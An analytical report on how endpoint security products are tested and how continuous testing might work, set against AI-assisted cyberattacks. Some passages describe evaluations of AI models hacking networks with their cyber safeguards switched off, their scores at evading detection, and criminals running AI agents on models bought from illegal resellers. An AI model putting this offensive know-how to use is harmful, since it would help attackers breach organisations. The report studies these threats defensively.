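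A real attacker would face more obstacles. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards meant to make the models refuse such work. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Without defenders, an intruder can set off alarms without consequence. Their absence could matter a great deal, because the models seem to have improved less at hiding than at breaking in. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, so it is uncertain how well Zero Energy represents a well-defended company.

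The result supports the part of Talos's argument about skill and effort. If someone obtains such a model without its safeguards, a network intrusion that used to need an expert may cost a few hundred dollars. The result is weaker evidence about how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, because AISI measured how long a model took to get through a whole network, not how soon after a flaw's disclosure a model could exploit it. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the model can't have influenced the CrowdStrike figure for January to June.

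### What attackers are doing with AI

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described real attacks a week earlier, on 24 November. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use AI-agent software originally designed for red-team exercises, combined with cheap open models or with access to commercial ones from illegal resellers.

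The NCSC found that, compared with people working without such software, these attackers work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and can operate cheaply at scale. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agents ran tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agency thought standard good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Some of these weaknesses are not the kind of software flaw that CVE lists. The NCSC's examples include a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. Either might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. Time to exploit doesn't capture this change because it is counted from the date a weakness is disclosed, and nobody disclosed these.

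The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, which for now favours security products that look for suspicious behaviour. The NCSC warned, however, that future tools might be stealthier. Because the attackers' methods are familiar, an annual test may still show which products block them, but it is a poorer guide to whether a product and its operators can respond to faster attacks in time.

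Three weeks before this finding, UK officials said that AI had greatly increased the number of flaws found, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Their statement is compatible with the finding, because attackers can launch many more attacks without exploiting many more distinct flaws, and some AI-assisted attacks may replace ones people would have carried out by hand.

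### How much is due to AI?

Most of the long decline happened too early for AI agents to have caused it. Google's mean time to exploit fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop came by 2023, about three years before any model completed the easier of the two AISI ranges. Mandiant judged that breaches in 2025 were still not the direct result of AI, and that most came from human and organisational failures.

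Attackers have also become faster by organising their work differently, which does not require AI. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to another group, which steals data or demands a ransom. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security attributes the change to the first group installing the second group's malware directly, without first advertising the access on underground forums.

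Public exploit code is another cause, and it explains much of what CrowdStrike saw in the Linux case. Anyone can copy a working proof of concept within minutes, because the researcher who published it has already done the hardest part. AI may help an attacker adapt the code to more targets, as it did in Burton's account.

The growing number of disclosures is more clearly linked to AI, because AI produces many of them. Defenders do much of this work. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Of more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, 126 had received CVE entries and attackers had exploited one. These numbers suggest that flaws found with AI are no more dangerous than others, but they cover only reported flaws, and attackers who find flaws with AI have good reason not to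 report them.

Even flaws found by defenders can help attackers, since a patch reveals the flaw it fixes. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argues that AI's ability to find flaws currently benefits defenders more. But he also expects attackers to use AI to derive exploits from patches as soon as vendors release them, shrinking the time left for patching to "immediately". Garrity's count of quickly exploited flaws, steady at about 200, shows no sign of such a speedup up to June. But Microsoft's largest releases and the rise that the NCSC reported came later.

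Comparing how quickly attackers exploit flaws with and without public exploit code would give a clearer answer. Attackers can copy public code without AI, but for other flaws they have to write the exploit themselves, which agents should make easier. If the time to exploit flaws without public code began to fall sharply after April 2026, that would be good evidence that AI was the cause. CrowdStrike's 88% figure can't provide this evidence because it covers only flaws with a public proof of concept.

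## How are security products tested now, and what do the results miss?

AVLab tests products by sending them hundreds of separate files. A company also needs to know what happens once an intruder is inside its network and moving from one computer to the next. MITRE, AV-Comparatives and the British laboratory SE Labs each run a programme that tries to find this out by staging whole attacks. These programmes mainly test endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record what happens on each computer so that security staff can notice an intruder and intervene.

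### MITRE's Enterprise evaluations

MITRE runs its Enterprise evaluation once a year, and vendors take part voluntarily. Analysts first study public reports about real attackers, choose which groups to imitate and break their methods into steps, according to Trifiletti in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. A second team builds the attack tools and a network to use them on. A third works out what a product should be able to detect at each step. Vendors receive a document describing the scope, but they don't know which of the techniques in it MITRE will use, as its technical lead, Lex Crumpton, explained in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses*. MITRE then carries out the attack with Caldera, its own software for automating such exercises.

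In the 2025 round, MITRE (2025) imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks employees into giving it access, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. For the first time, part of the attack took place in a cloud environment, on computers rented from a provider. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a larger and more realistic network than before, which included "unmanaged" devices, such as a contractor's laptop, that do not have the security product installed. Many of the products missed activity on those devices.

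MITRE scores detection and protection separately. In the two detection tests of 2025, it recorded which of the attacker's steps each product detected. In the seven protection tests, it checked whether each product stopped the attack, and whether it did so before the attacker had stolen passwords or gained lasting access. One of the seven contained only harmless activity, and products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. MITRE dropped another, in which the attacker tampered with the trust between login systems, because the attack was too hard to distinguish from an administrator's ordinary work. Security products face the same difficulty in real networks, so buyers have reason to worry about this kind of attack.

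The protection tests are optional. ESET, a vendor that has taken part for five years, says only about two-thirds of participants generally take them.

MITRE publishes every result but does not rank the products or judge which results are better. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on what to buy, finds that many security staff struggle to interpret the data. For example, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of alerts in each detection test, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Some products combine many related observations into a single case, which is easier for staff to handle, so a low count does not mean that a product missed more.

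A perfect detection score can also mislead. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* points out that some of the steps MITRE counts are things ordinary users do, such as opening a command window on a Unix computer. A product that raised an alert every time would get credit for the step but would also alert staff all day. ESET, which scored 66.67%, says it deliberately does not pursue full coverage. ESET has an interest in defending its score, but Forrester, which had no product in the test, makes a similar argument.

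In 2024 vendors could also improve their results during the test by changing their product's settings on an optional fourth day and repeating steps it had missed, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*. MITRE labelled any detection obtained this way, so readers could disregard it. Palo Alto Networks, itself a participant, advised them to do so when judging a product's effectiveness, because a real security team gets no second attempt at the same step.

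### Why vendors left

The number of vendors in the Enterprise evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Poireault's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (2026). Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed on 12 September. All three gave similar reasons. SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to prioritise product and engineering work, Palo Alto Networks (2025) to shift its engineering and testing resources, and Microsoft to concentrate on an internal security initiative and new products.

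Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave a fuller explanation in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He agreed that taking part requires a lot of staff time, and said that MITRE makes the test harder every year and "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". MITRE used to hold an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives, but it had lapsed over the previous couple of years. Vishal Santharam of the software company ManageEngine added that MITRE had begun counting alerts in 2024, that vendors find it hard to keep that number down, and that the cloud part of the 2025 test was unfamiliar to them.

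Others thought the test had lost its value. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, called it "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily to gain publicity rather than improve security. He also considered it outdated and too focused on endpoints, though CrowdStrike took part in 2025. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity called the test a distraction from building better products.

There is no direct evidence that the three vendors left because they expected poor results, though a vendor that does has an obvious motive to stay away. Microsoft was still using its 2024 result in its marketing that December, and Palo Alto Networks said it had detected every technique in the previous two rounds. Palo Alto Networks has since joined SE Labs' programme, so it had not given up on outside testing.

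The three companies also account for only part of the decline. Eleven of the 19 vendors on the 2024 list published by Otto, including Cisco, were not among MITRE's 2025 participants, while three others joined.

These changes limit what a buyer can learn. Microsoft took part in 2024 without CrowdStrike, and CrowdStrike took part in 2025 without Microsoft, so a company choosing between their products could not compare them in either round. It also could not compare Microsoft's 2024 results with CrowdStrike's 2025 results, because MITRE imitates different attackers each year. Clancy himself warned against using the series to measure progress over time.

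MITRE has presented the fall in participation as normal. Trifiletti writes that participation varies with the programme's "natural tempo" and vendors' priorities. But MITRE also made changes. Clancy promised to revive the vendor forum for 2026, and in February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme, including the evaluations. The MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's event listing *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results" for the 2026 round. A common score could make the results easier to read. "No vendor-controlled results" may mean that vendors can no longer change settings and try again, although the listing does not define the phrase.

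### SE Labs' PIVOT

SE Labs presented its new testing programme, PIVOT, on 15 September 2026. Its testers imitate state-backed and criminal groups and carry out each attack from the first break-in to the theft or destruction of data. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have confirmed they are taking part. SE Labs started the attacks in July, planned to finish in October and expects to publish the results in January 2027.

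Before this, SE Labs ran a pilot and agreed with the vendors to keep the results private. According to SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot*, the testers mapped the network, looked for ways to gain administrator rights, and moved from the first computer to others. They also misused tools built into the operating system, a tactic known as "living off the land", which leaves no malicious file for a product to find. Some attacks began with a fraudulent email that contained no malware.

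Several rules make it harder for vendors to prepare for the test:

- Vendors learn when testing starts and ends, but not when an attack will come.
- SE Labs reveals which groups it has imitated only after testing is complete.
- Vendors may not adjust their products during the test, apart from standard updates that all customers receive.
- SE Labs encourages vendors to submit settings that resemble a typical customer's, and it forbids artificial ones.

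PIVOT builds on SE Labs' existing method for testing products against targeted attacks. The 2022 version of SE Labs' *Enterprise Advanced Security Testing Methodology* describes the scoring, although PIVOT's numbers may differ. A product starts each attack with 4 points and loses points only if the attacker manages to do something harmful. It then loses points for each stage the attacker completed: half a point for delivering a malicious file, another half for running it, 1 for carrying out commands, 2 for gaining higher privileges, and a total of 5 for the remaining stages, which include moving to a second computer and acting there.

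A product that stops the attacker at once therefore scores 4. One that lets the attacker run commands but go no further scores 2, and one that fails completely scores −5. Different products can have similar totals. Over ten attacks, a product that stops eight immediately and fails completely on two scores 8 × 4 − 2 × 5 = 22. A product that stops all ten, but only after the attacker has run some commands, scores 10 × 2 = 20. A company that could not survive a complete breach might well prefer the second product despite its lower total, but it would need the results for each attack to see the difference.

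The 2022 method uses different scoring for products set only to detect attacks. SE Labs sorts the seven stages into four groups, and a product that detects any stage in a group earns that group's 10 points. A product can earn all 40 points while missing three of the seven stages. This avoids rewarding the indiscriminate alerts that Forrester criticised in MITRE's test, but the score no longer shows exactly what the product detected.

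SE Labs will give the analyst firms Gartner and Forrester access to the underlying evidence before publication. Poireault describes this as verification, but SE Labs' chief executive, Simon Edwards, says only that analysts can examine the evidence and add their own interpretation. They could catch an unsupported conclusion, but they would not repeat the attacks. Their access may still matter a great deal if Pescatore's guess is right that most companies rely on analysts' rankings to choose products.

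SE Labs says Cisco took part in the pilot, but Cisco is not among the five vendors named for the public round. SE Labs does not say the list is complete, so Cisco may be taking part without having announced it.

### AV-Comparatives' endpoint test

On 15 September 2026, the day SE Labs presented PIVOT, AV-Comparatives released the results of its yearly Endpoint Prevention and Response test. Eleven of 14 products passed, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). A machine-written news brief, DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), gives more details, which need confirmation from the laboratory's full report. According to the brief, testing began in May and used 50 multi-stage attacks, from a deceptive email to the theft of data, some of which the laboratory built with help from AI. The 11 products that passed each scored at least 92% overall and received the top rating,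 "Certified Leader".

If the score is a simple success rate, each of the 50 attacks is worth two percentage points. Three attacks would then separate a product at 92% from one at 98%, and a slightly different choice of attacks could reverse their order. Each sample counts for less in AVLab's larger monthly test, but a sample is one file, not a whole intrusion. The certificate doesn't narrow a buyer's choice much, because nearly four in five products earned it. Bitdefender (2026), one of the 11, advertised 100% prevention.

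More is known about how the laboratory scored the 2025 edition, which also had 50 attacks. AV-Comparatives (2025) distinguished an active response, in which the product stops the attack itself, from a passive one, in which it reports the attack so that staff can act. A passive response is less useful to a company with no staff on duty at night.

AV-Comparatives also estimated what each product would cost per computer over five years. The estimate included the purchase price and the cost of mistakenly blocking legitimate work and of delays, such as when employees wait for a product to analyse a file. CybersecAsia (2025) reports that the assessment also covered the financial effects of breaches.

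Counting staff time can change which product is cheaper. Suppose that product X costs $50 per computer over five years and product Y costs $65. If false alarms and delays waste $30 of staff time per computer with X and $5 with Y, the totals are $80 and $70. A company with 5,000 computers would save $50,000 by choosing Y. But such totals depend on assumptions about wages and the likely cost of a breach, which vary far more between companies than the number of attacks a product blocks in the same test.

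### How old are the results?

By the time a laboratory publishes a result, both the product and the attacks may have changed. If SE Labs publishes its PIVOT results in January 2027, an attack it ran in July 2026 will be about six months old (154 to 214 days), and one from October will be about three months old (62 to 122 days).

If a vendor releases a new version every month, customers in January will be running software six versions newer than the one SE Labs attacked in July. They will also keep using the result until the next one appears. If PIVOT follows the same calendar every year, the latest published results in December 2027 will still include the July 2026 attack, about 17 months after it took place.

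Simpler tests produce results sooner. The table assumes that each laboratory attacked products throughout the period in the second column. The date for SE Labs' quarterly test comes from AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026).

| Test | Period of attacks | Publication | Age of newest attack | Age of oldest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVLab, January round | January 2026 | 18 February 2026 | 18 days | 48 days |
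| SE Labs, quarterly endpoint test | April to June 2026 | 18 August 2026 | 49 days | 139 days |
| SE Labs, PIVOT | July to October 2026 | 15 January 2027 (assumed) | 76 days | 198 days |

How much the delay matters depends on what the attack tested. At the rate VulnCheck recorded for the first half of 2026, evidence of attacks on about 500 more flaws would emerge between a PIVOT attack in July and the results in January. A July result is weak evidence of whether a product can block exploits for those flaws. Methods such as stealing a password or misusing an administrator's tools change more slowly, and the NCSC found in November that even AI-assisted attackers were relying on familiar weaknesses. PIVOT and MITRE's evaluation concentrate on such methods, so their results should stay useful longer than a list of blocked exploits.

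The attacks can also be old before testing begins. MITRE uses public reports to imitate the attacks of known groups, and these reports appear only after someone has discovered and studied a real attack. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* therefore treats detecting such an attack as the minimum to expect of a product.

An old test result can also underrate a product. SE Labs shares its findings with vendors before publication so that they can fix weaknesses in their products. A weakness found in July may therefore be gone by January, when buyers first read about it. However, a later update may also have broken something that worked in July.

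### Settings, attackers and repairs

A test result applies to the settings the laboratory used, which may differ from a customer's, as with the change in settings that MITRE allowed in 2024. The result also depends on which products were tested. In the 2025 round, Trend Micro combined its tools for protecting endpoints, networks and cloud systems with one for finding weaknesses in advance. Cyberani's entry was part of a service in which its staff monitor the customer's network. A customer that buys only an endpoint product from either company can't expect the same result.

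SE Labs' rule about typical settings should reduce this problem, but vendors submit the settings and have an incentive to choose strict ones. A company that has loosened its settings after a series of false alarms may get less protection than the product provided in the test. A laboratory network is also much quieter than a real one. TechSpective (2025) notes that MITRE's evaluations do not reproduce the encrypted traffic, unpredictable users and overlapping signals of a working company. On a real network, an alert that was easy to see in the laboratory could go unread.

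The simulated attacks in these tests are also limited. Software such as Caldera can repeat an attack exactly, but a real intruder adapts. ESET complained that many of MITRE's protection tests in 2024 consisted of isolated steps, some of which could be harmless in real use. A product that waits for several suspicious signs before blocking anything might fail such a test but still stop a complete attack. MITRE's 2025 protection tests also covered separate stages, whereas PIVOT follows each attack from beginning to end.

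SE Labs argues that only people can imitate attackers properly, because automated tools follow scripts. It admits that testing with people is more expensive and can take eight weeks or more. SE Labs sells this kind of test, so its view is not neutral. It is also unclear how much freedom its testers have. In its account of the pilot, SE Labs says that its scenarios show how products perform as attacks "evolve and adapt". But SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the programme's own page, says that all products will face the same scenarios under controlled conditions. If testers followed the same plan against every product, their work would be more scripted than SE Labs' argument implies.

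Human testers may also be too slow. Edwards cites attacks by autonomous AI agents and "machine-speed threats" as reasons for PIVOT, but SE Labs has assigned a team of people to carry out the test attacks. Suppose a product needs four minutes to connect several warning signs and disconnect a computer. It could stop a person who spends ten minutes deciding on each step and still be too late against an agent that needs thirty seconds. AV-Comparatives reportedly had help from AI in building some of its attacks, but that doesn't show how fast the attacks ran.

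None of the three programmes has announced a public retest of individual failures. If a product missed one of Mustang Panda's steps in MITRE's 2025 round, the next round may not show whether the vendor has fixed the problem, because MITRE changes the attackers every year. The repeat attempts in 2024 took place within days, so they showed what changing settings could achieve, but not whether a lasting fix worked for customers.

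SE Labs comes closer to what Liles wants. It records every step of an attack, including the commands its testers type, so that a vendor can replay the attack and check its repair. This helps engineers, but the vendor is then judging its own work, and an exact replay doesn't test the repair against close variants. Buyers still lack a second published result from SE Labs itself.

### What a fixed test does well

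A fixed set of attacks helps buyers compare products. Every product faces the same task, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the products or their settings than from the attacker. In MITRE's test with harmless activity, for example, three products blocked actions that others allowed. A buyer can compare these results directly because every product faced the same activity. If the activity had differed, those three might have had a harder test.

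A fixed test is also easier for outsiders to check. The laboratory can rerun a disputed step, and analysts can look for mistakes in the evidence before buyers rely on it. This work takes up part of the delay before publication. At least two months will pass between the end of October and the release of PIVOT's results. Publishing on the last day of testing would leave Gartner and Forrester no time to examine the complete evidence.

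A fixed test can still be unpredictable. SE Labs can give every product the same attacks and keep its choice of groups secret until the end. But once the laboratory reveals the attacks, vendors can prepare for them, so a high score in a repeat of the test could reflect that preparation more than any general improvement.

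## What would continuous testing involve?

A laboratory that tested products continuously would have to keep them running between attacks, decide when to attack them, and check the vendors' repairs. Liles mentions several parts of this work in the post but doesn't arrange them into a procedure. The table shows one possible procedure and where it goes beyond the post.

| Step | What Liles's post contains |
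|---|---|
| 1. Keep products installed and updating in realistic networks | Representative customer environments, but no permanent installation |
| 2. Start a test on a schedule, and also when attackers begin using a flaw or a product changes | The word "continuous", but no timetable or triggers |
| 3. Run the attack | Adaptive testing |
| 4. Record the attack and the response | Repeatable evidence |
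| 5. Tell the vendor what failed | Nothing |
| 6. Test the repair | Checks on whether implemented fixes work |
| 7. Publish a dated result and keep it current | Nothing |

### Keeping products running and choosing when to attack

AVLab restores its machines to a saved state after testing each file. Customers' machines change over months as staff add exceptions after false alarms and some computers miss updates. A laboratory could reproduce some of these changes by keeping a product installed in the same simulated network for a year. It would still save a copy of the network before each attack so that it could undo the damage, but the copy would include the exceptions and missed updates.

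The network would also need some unpatched programs. If a laboratory installed every patch on the day of release, exploits for the patched flaws would fail whichever product was running, so the laboratory couldn't measure how well a product protects customers who haven't patched yet.

Scheduled tests limit how long a failure can go unnoticed. If an update breaks part of a product's protection at a random moment, a yearly test that includes the relevant attack will reveal the problem after six months on average, and a weekly test after three and a half days. If the laboratory starts a test as soon as the update arrives, it could find the problem within hours. But it can't see every change, because many products query the vendor's servers, where the vendor can alter what the product blocks without changing the version number on the customer's computer. Only scheduled tests would catch such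 changes, so the laboratory needs both kinds of test.

Newly exploited flaws are a more demanding trigger because there are so many of them. VulnCheck counted 495 in the first half of 2026, or about 19 a week. A laboratory could skip flaws in software that its networks don't contain. For each of the others, it would need a working exploit and would have to confirm that the exploit succeeds on an unprotected machine. If no public proof of concept exists, the laboratory may start its test well after the real attacks begin.

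In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss the same timing problem for outside audits of AI companies and propose checking more often the things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and leave whatever changes daily to automated monitoring. A security laboratory could similarly run a full campaign by human attackers once a year, a short set of automated attacks after each product update, and a separate test for each important new exploit. Brundage and colleagues also warn auditors not to overreact to changes, and note that there is no agreement on how large a change in an AI system should require a new certificate.

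### From the attack to a published result

During the attack, the laboratory would record the product's version and settings, the attacker's commands and the product's responses. All the machines' clocks need to be synchronized, because a two-minute difference between two of them could make a three-minute containment time appear as one minute or five.

The laboratory then has to decide how much to reveal, and when. Publishing the whole method at once would show attackers how to get past the product, but waiting for a repair could let a slow vendor keep the failure from buyers for months. The laboratory could instead promptly announce what kind of attack the product missed, and release the technical steps only after a repair passes the retest. Even a short announcement would help attackers narrow their search, so the most serious failures might justify delaying it for a fixed period.

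A rolling result also needs a rule for when it lapses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should state the conditions it depends on, such as the version and settings, and that the auditor should flag or downgrade it when one of them changes materially. Applied strictly, this would cancel the certificate of a product that updates nightly after every update. A more practical rule might keep the result valid as long as the product passes the short set of attacks after each update, and mark it as out of date if the laboratory hasn't run that set for, say, 30 days.

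### Three measurements

Each of the three jobs in Liles's post needs a measurement. The post doesn't define any, so the definitions below are one possible set.

**Protection** is the number of attacks the product stops divided by the number the laboratory runs. "Stops" needs a fixed definition, for example that the attack fails before the intruder runs a command on a second computer or copies any data. The laboratory would report protection separately for each environment, along with the number of harmless actions the product blocked.

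In **fix verification**, the laboratory checks a repair by repeating the original attack and then trying close variants. It also reruns a set of ordinary work tasks, along with attacks the product stopped before the repair, because a repair can break something else. The repair passes only if all these checks succeed.

**Containment time** is the time from the start of an attack until the intruder can spread no further. The laboratory measures it for attacks that the product didn't stop immediately, and reports the median and the 95th percentile. It could also publish the time from detection to containment, but that figure leaves out the time before detection.

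### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory runs the same 20 attacks against an endpoint product in two simulated networks, an office and a hospital, for a total of 40 attacks. It ends each run after eight hours. These figures are invented.

| | Office | Hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Stopped | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Contained later | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Never contained | 0 | 3 | 3 |

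The product stops 85% of the attacks in the office but only 55% in the hospital. The combined figure of 70% is wrong for both networks, and it depends on how the attacks are divided between them. If the laboratory ran three-quarters of its attacks in the office, the figure would rise to about 78%.

The product contained nine attacks after 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 120 minutes. Three others were still active when the laboratory ended the run. If the laboratory leaves those three out, the median containment time is 10 minutes and the 95th percentile is 120 minutes. If it ranks them as the slowest, the median is 25 minutes, halfway between the sixth and seventh of the 12 values, and the 95th percentile is more than eight hours. The laboratory needs only the rank of the three attacks for these figures, but it would need their exact containment times to calculate a mean.

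If a laboratory leaves out the attacks that a product never contained, the product's containment times can even improve when the product gets worse. Suppose an update leaves the product unable to contain the attack that used to take it 120 minutes. That attack drops out of the calculation, so the median falls from 10 minutes to 9 and the 95th percentile from 120 minutes to 50. A laboratory should therefore include every attack that got through, and also state how many the product never contained.

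Even a correct containment time can mislead on its own. Suppose the vendor improves the product so that it immediately stops the three attacks it used to contain in 4, 5 and 6 minutes. Protection rises from 28 attacks to 31, but the nine that still get through are the harder ones, and their median containment time is 50 minutes, twice the old figure. A buyer who looked only at containment would think the product had become slower. With so few attacks left, the 95th percentile is the longest containment time, so one unusual run can change it.

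Staff at the hospital have set the product to ignore scripts (short programs) that an old scheduling system starts. In one of the three attacks that the product never contained there, the intruder uses this exception to run a script that copies patient records to an outside server. The laboratory tells the vendor on 3 March and retests each repair with four variants of the attack and 200 ordinary tasks.

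| Date of test | Repair | Original attack | Variants stopped | Ordinary tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | None | Not contained | – | 0 of 200 |
| 10 March | Block scripts that contain a particular command | Stopped | 3 of 4 | 0 of 200 |
| 17 March | Block every script from the scheduling system | Stopped | 4 of 4 | 1 of 200 |
| 25 March | Block only scripts that contact unapproved servers | Stopped | 4 of 4 | 0 of 200 |

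The repair of 10 March misses a variant in which the intruder encodes the command so that the product doesn't recognise it. If the laboratory repeated only its original 40 attacks, the product's score would rise to 29 out of 40 even though a slightly more careful intruder could still steal the records. The repair of 17 March stops that variant, but it also blocks the job that prints the next day's patient list. The last repair passes every check, including a rerun of the 28 attacks the product originally stopped.

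The vendor could truthfully advertise that it blocked the attack within seven days, but the hospital had to wait 22 days for a repair that worked and didn't disrupt the wards. A rolling result could show both dates, while an annual report might show only a failure in March or a success the following year.

The vendor had to learn how the encoded variant got through before it could make its second attempt. The laboratory would need new variants for later retests because the vendor would already know that one.

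### A temporary fix that also needs testing

On 23 November 2026, eight days before Liles's post, Cisco and OpenAI released Shirudo, a free tool that protects Linux systems while their owners prepare a patch. *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo* (Zorz, 2026) describes each protection, or "shield", as a small program that blocks the specific behaviour an exploit depends on. Shirudo relies on eBPF, which lets Linux load extra code into the running operating system without a restart. An AI agent can write the shield, but a human operator approves it before it takes effect.

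According to Isovalent's *Cisco and OpenAI introduce Shirudo*, written by the Cisco team that developed the tool, Shirudo is a rewrite of the team's 2022 security software Tetragon, which also underlies a protection feature in Cisco's products. Shirudo lets agents write code directly instead of using Tetragon's policy language, which was designed for people. That code can also replace the vulnerable part of a program or help staff notice an attack.

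The main difficulty is that an exploit and a legitimate request may use the same Linux operation. Geller (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation* that blocking that operation entirely could take the service offline. Shirudo therefore lets a team check, before a shield goes live, that it stops the attack and lets normal traffic through. Both checks are part of fix verification.

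In the test that OpenAI and Cisco announced with the release, OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote a shield for Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java software platform. The shield added a check to the part of Java that decodes Base64, a common way of writing data as text. The team attached it to a running copy of the search software Elasticsearch, where it rejected an exploit attempt while Elasticsearch kept running. Zorz points out that the people who built the tool also ran this test and set its conditions.

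This shows that an agent can write a working shield for a real flaw. An outside laboratory would also need to try other ways of exploiting Java4Shell. It would need to send Elasticsearch varied valid Base64 data, including unusual data, and compare the responses with and without the shield, because a program can keep running while wrongly rejecting some users' requests.

The laboratory would have to test again once the patch arrived. If the exploit fails on a machine with both the shield and the patch, either one might have stopped it. The owner might then remove the shield and discover that the patch doesn't work. So the laboratory should run the exploit with neither protection, to confirm that it succeeds, then with the shield alone and the patch alone. It should also check that ordinary traffic passes with both in place, since a shield written for the old code could interfere with the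 new code.

Shirudo has features that would help with this work. A security chip in the machine records when protections load and unload, so a tester could tell which shields were active during an attack. The developers also often package a shield with files that reproduce the flaw, according to *shirudo*, a set of slides for Linux developers by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki. Anyone with those files could repeat the original test. But the slides describe agents that generate both the test cases and the shields. An agent that misunderstood the flaw could make the same mistake in both, and its shield would pass its own tests. A laboratory that wrote its variants separately would be more likely to notice the mistake.

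Speed is the strongest reason to test such fixes soon after release. Fastabend and colleagues consider 24 hours too long to wait for protection against a critical flaw. They cite an operator that updates and restarts its machines on a four-week cycle and needed 26 to 30 hours to temporarily protect all of them against a Linux flaw called CopyFail. If shields appear within hours and customers remove them after a few weeks, an annual test would miss most of them. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI, Cisco Unveil Open Source Tool to Shield Unpatched Linux Systems*, describes Shirudo as not yet ready for production use, so the problem isn't urgent for that tool.

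### Schemes that already run often or automatically

Several existing schemes do part of what a continuous laboratory would do. They differ in who does the checking and what a good result means. An effectiveness test shows whether a defence works against an attack, while a compliance check shows whether a product or company meets written requirements, which it may do even if an intruder could get past its defences.

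Recurring anti-malware tests come closest to independently measuring how effective products are over time. AVLab already has much of what continuous testing requires, including automated malware collection and nightly updates. It would mainly need to publish more often, add realistic networks and retest fixes. But its method is suited to single files, and a whole intrusion takes far longer to prepare and run. SE Labs needs months for a round of PIVOT.

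Some customers attack their own networks instead. *Who Needs a Pentest* (Fowler, 2023), a research paper for the SANS Institute, used MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue to examine whether a company could check the settings of its endpoint product this way, without a large team or a full penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in. Such checks aren't independent, since the buyer runs them, and the results usually stay private. Their great advantage is that they test the customer's real settings, so they can catch changes an outside laboratory couldn't, such as a particular hospital switching off a safeguard. Settings get worse with time, according to a September 2026 SANS paper by Christopher Sandoval, which examines how routine administration, patches and user activity weaken a server's protection between scheduled audits.

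Vendors supply some of the tools for these exercises. Narcisi (2026) reports in *Cisco Puts Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Behind AI Defense Red Teaming* that Cisco added Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to the adaptive red-teaming part of its AI Defense product in November 2026. The tool attacks customers' AI agents, so it doesn't test firewalls or endpoint protection, but it shows that a vendor can already sell attacks that adapt to the target. Cisco restricts the tool to authorised targets, links each exercise to a named operator and keeps a full record. A laboratory that let AI agents attack products around the clock would need similar precautions.

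The US standards agency NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run a much slower scheme for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module against a standard called FIPS 140-3, and government reviewers then check the evidence. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the process has taken up to two years, while makers release new software modules every few weeks or months. If a module has monthly releases, the certified version could be 24 releases out of date when the certificate is issued.

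Much of the delay came from too few staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documents. The new system gives the laboratory a list of the evidence required for the type of module submitted, accepts that evidence piece by piece in a standard format, and identifies gaps before a reviewer sees it. NIST has been introducing the system in 2026. Celi and colleagues still expect to need a human reviewer, for example to notice when a network switch has been submitted as a software module.

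This independent testing checks whether a product complies with a standard, not whether it stops a live attacker. It still suggests that a continuous laboratory could automate every attack and fall behind if people had to read all the evidence. The automation began with modules' first submissions. It leaves submissions that only repair a known flaw for a later phase, although a continuous scheme would have to handle repairs constantly.

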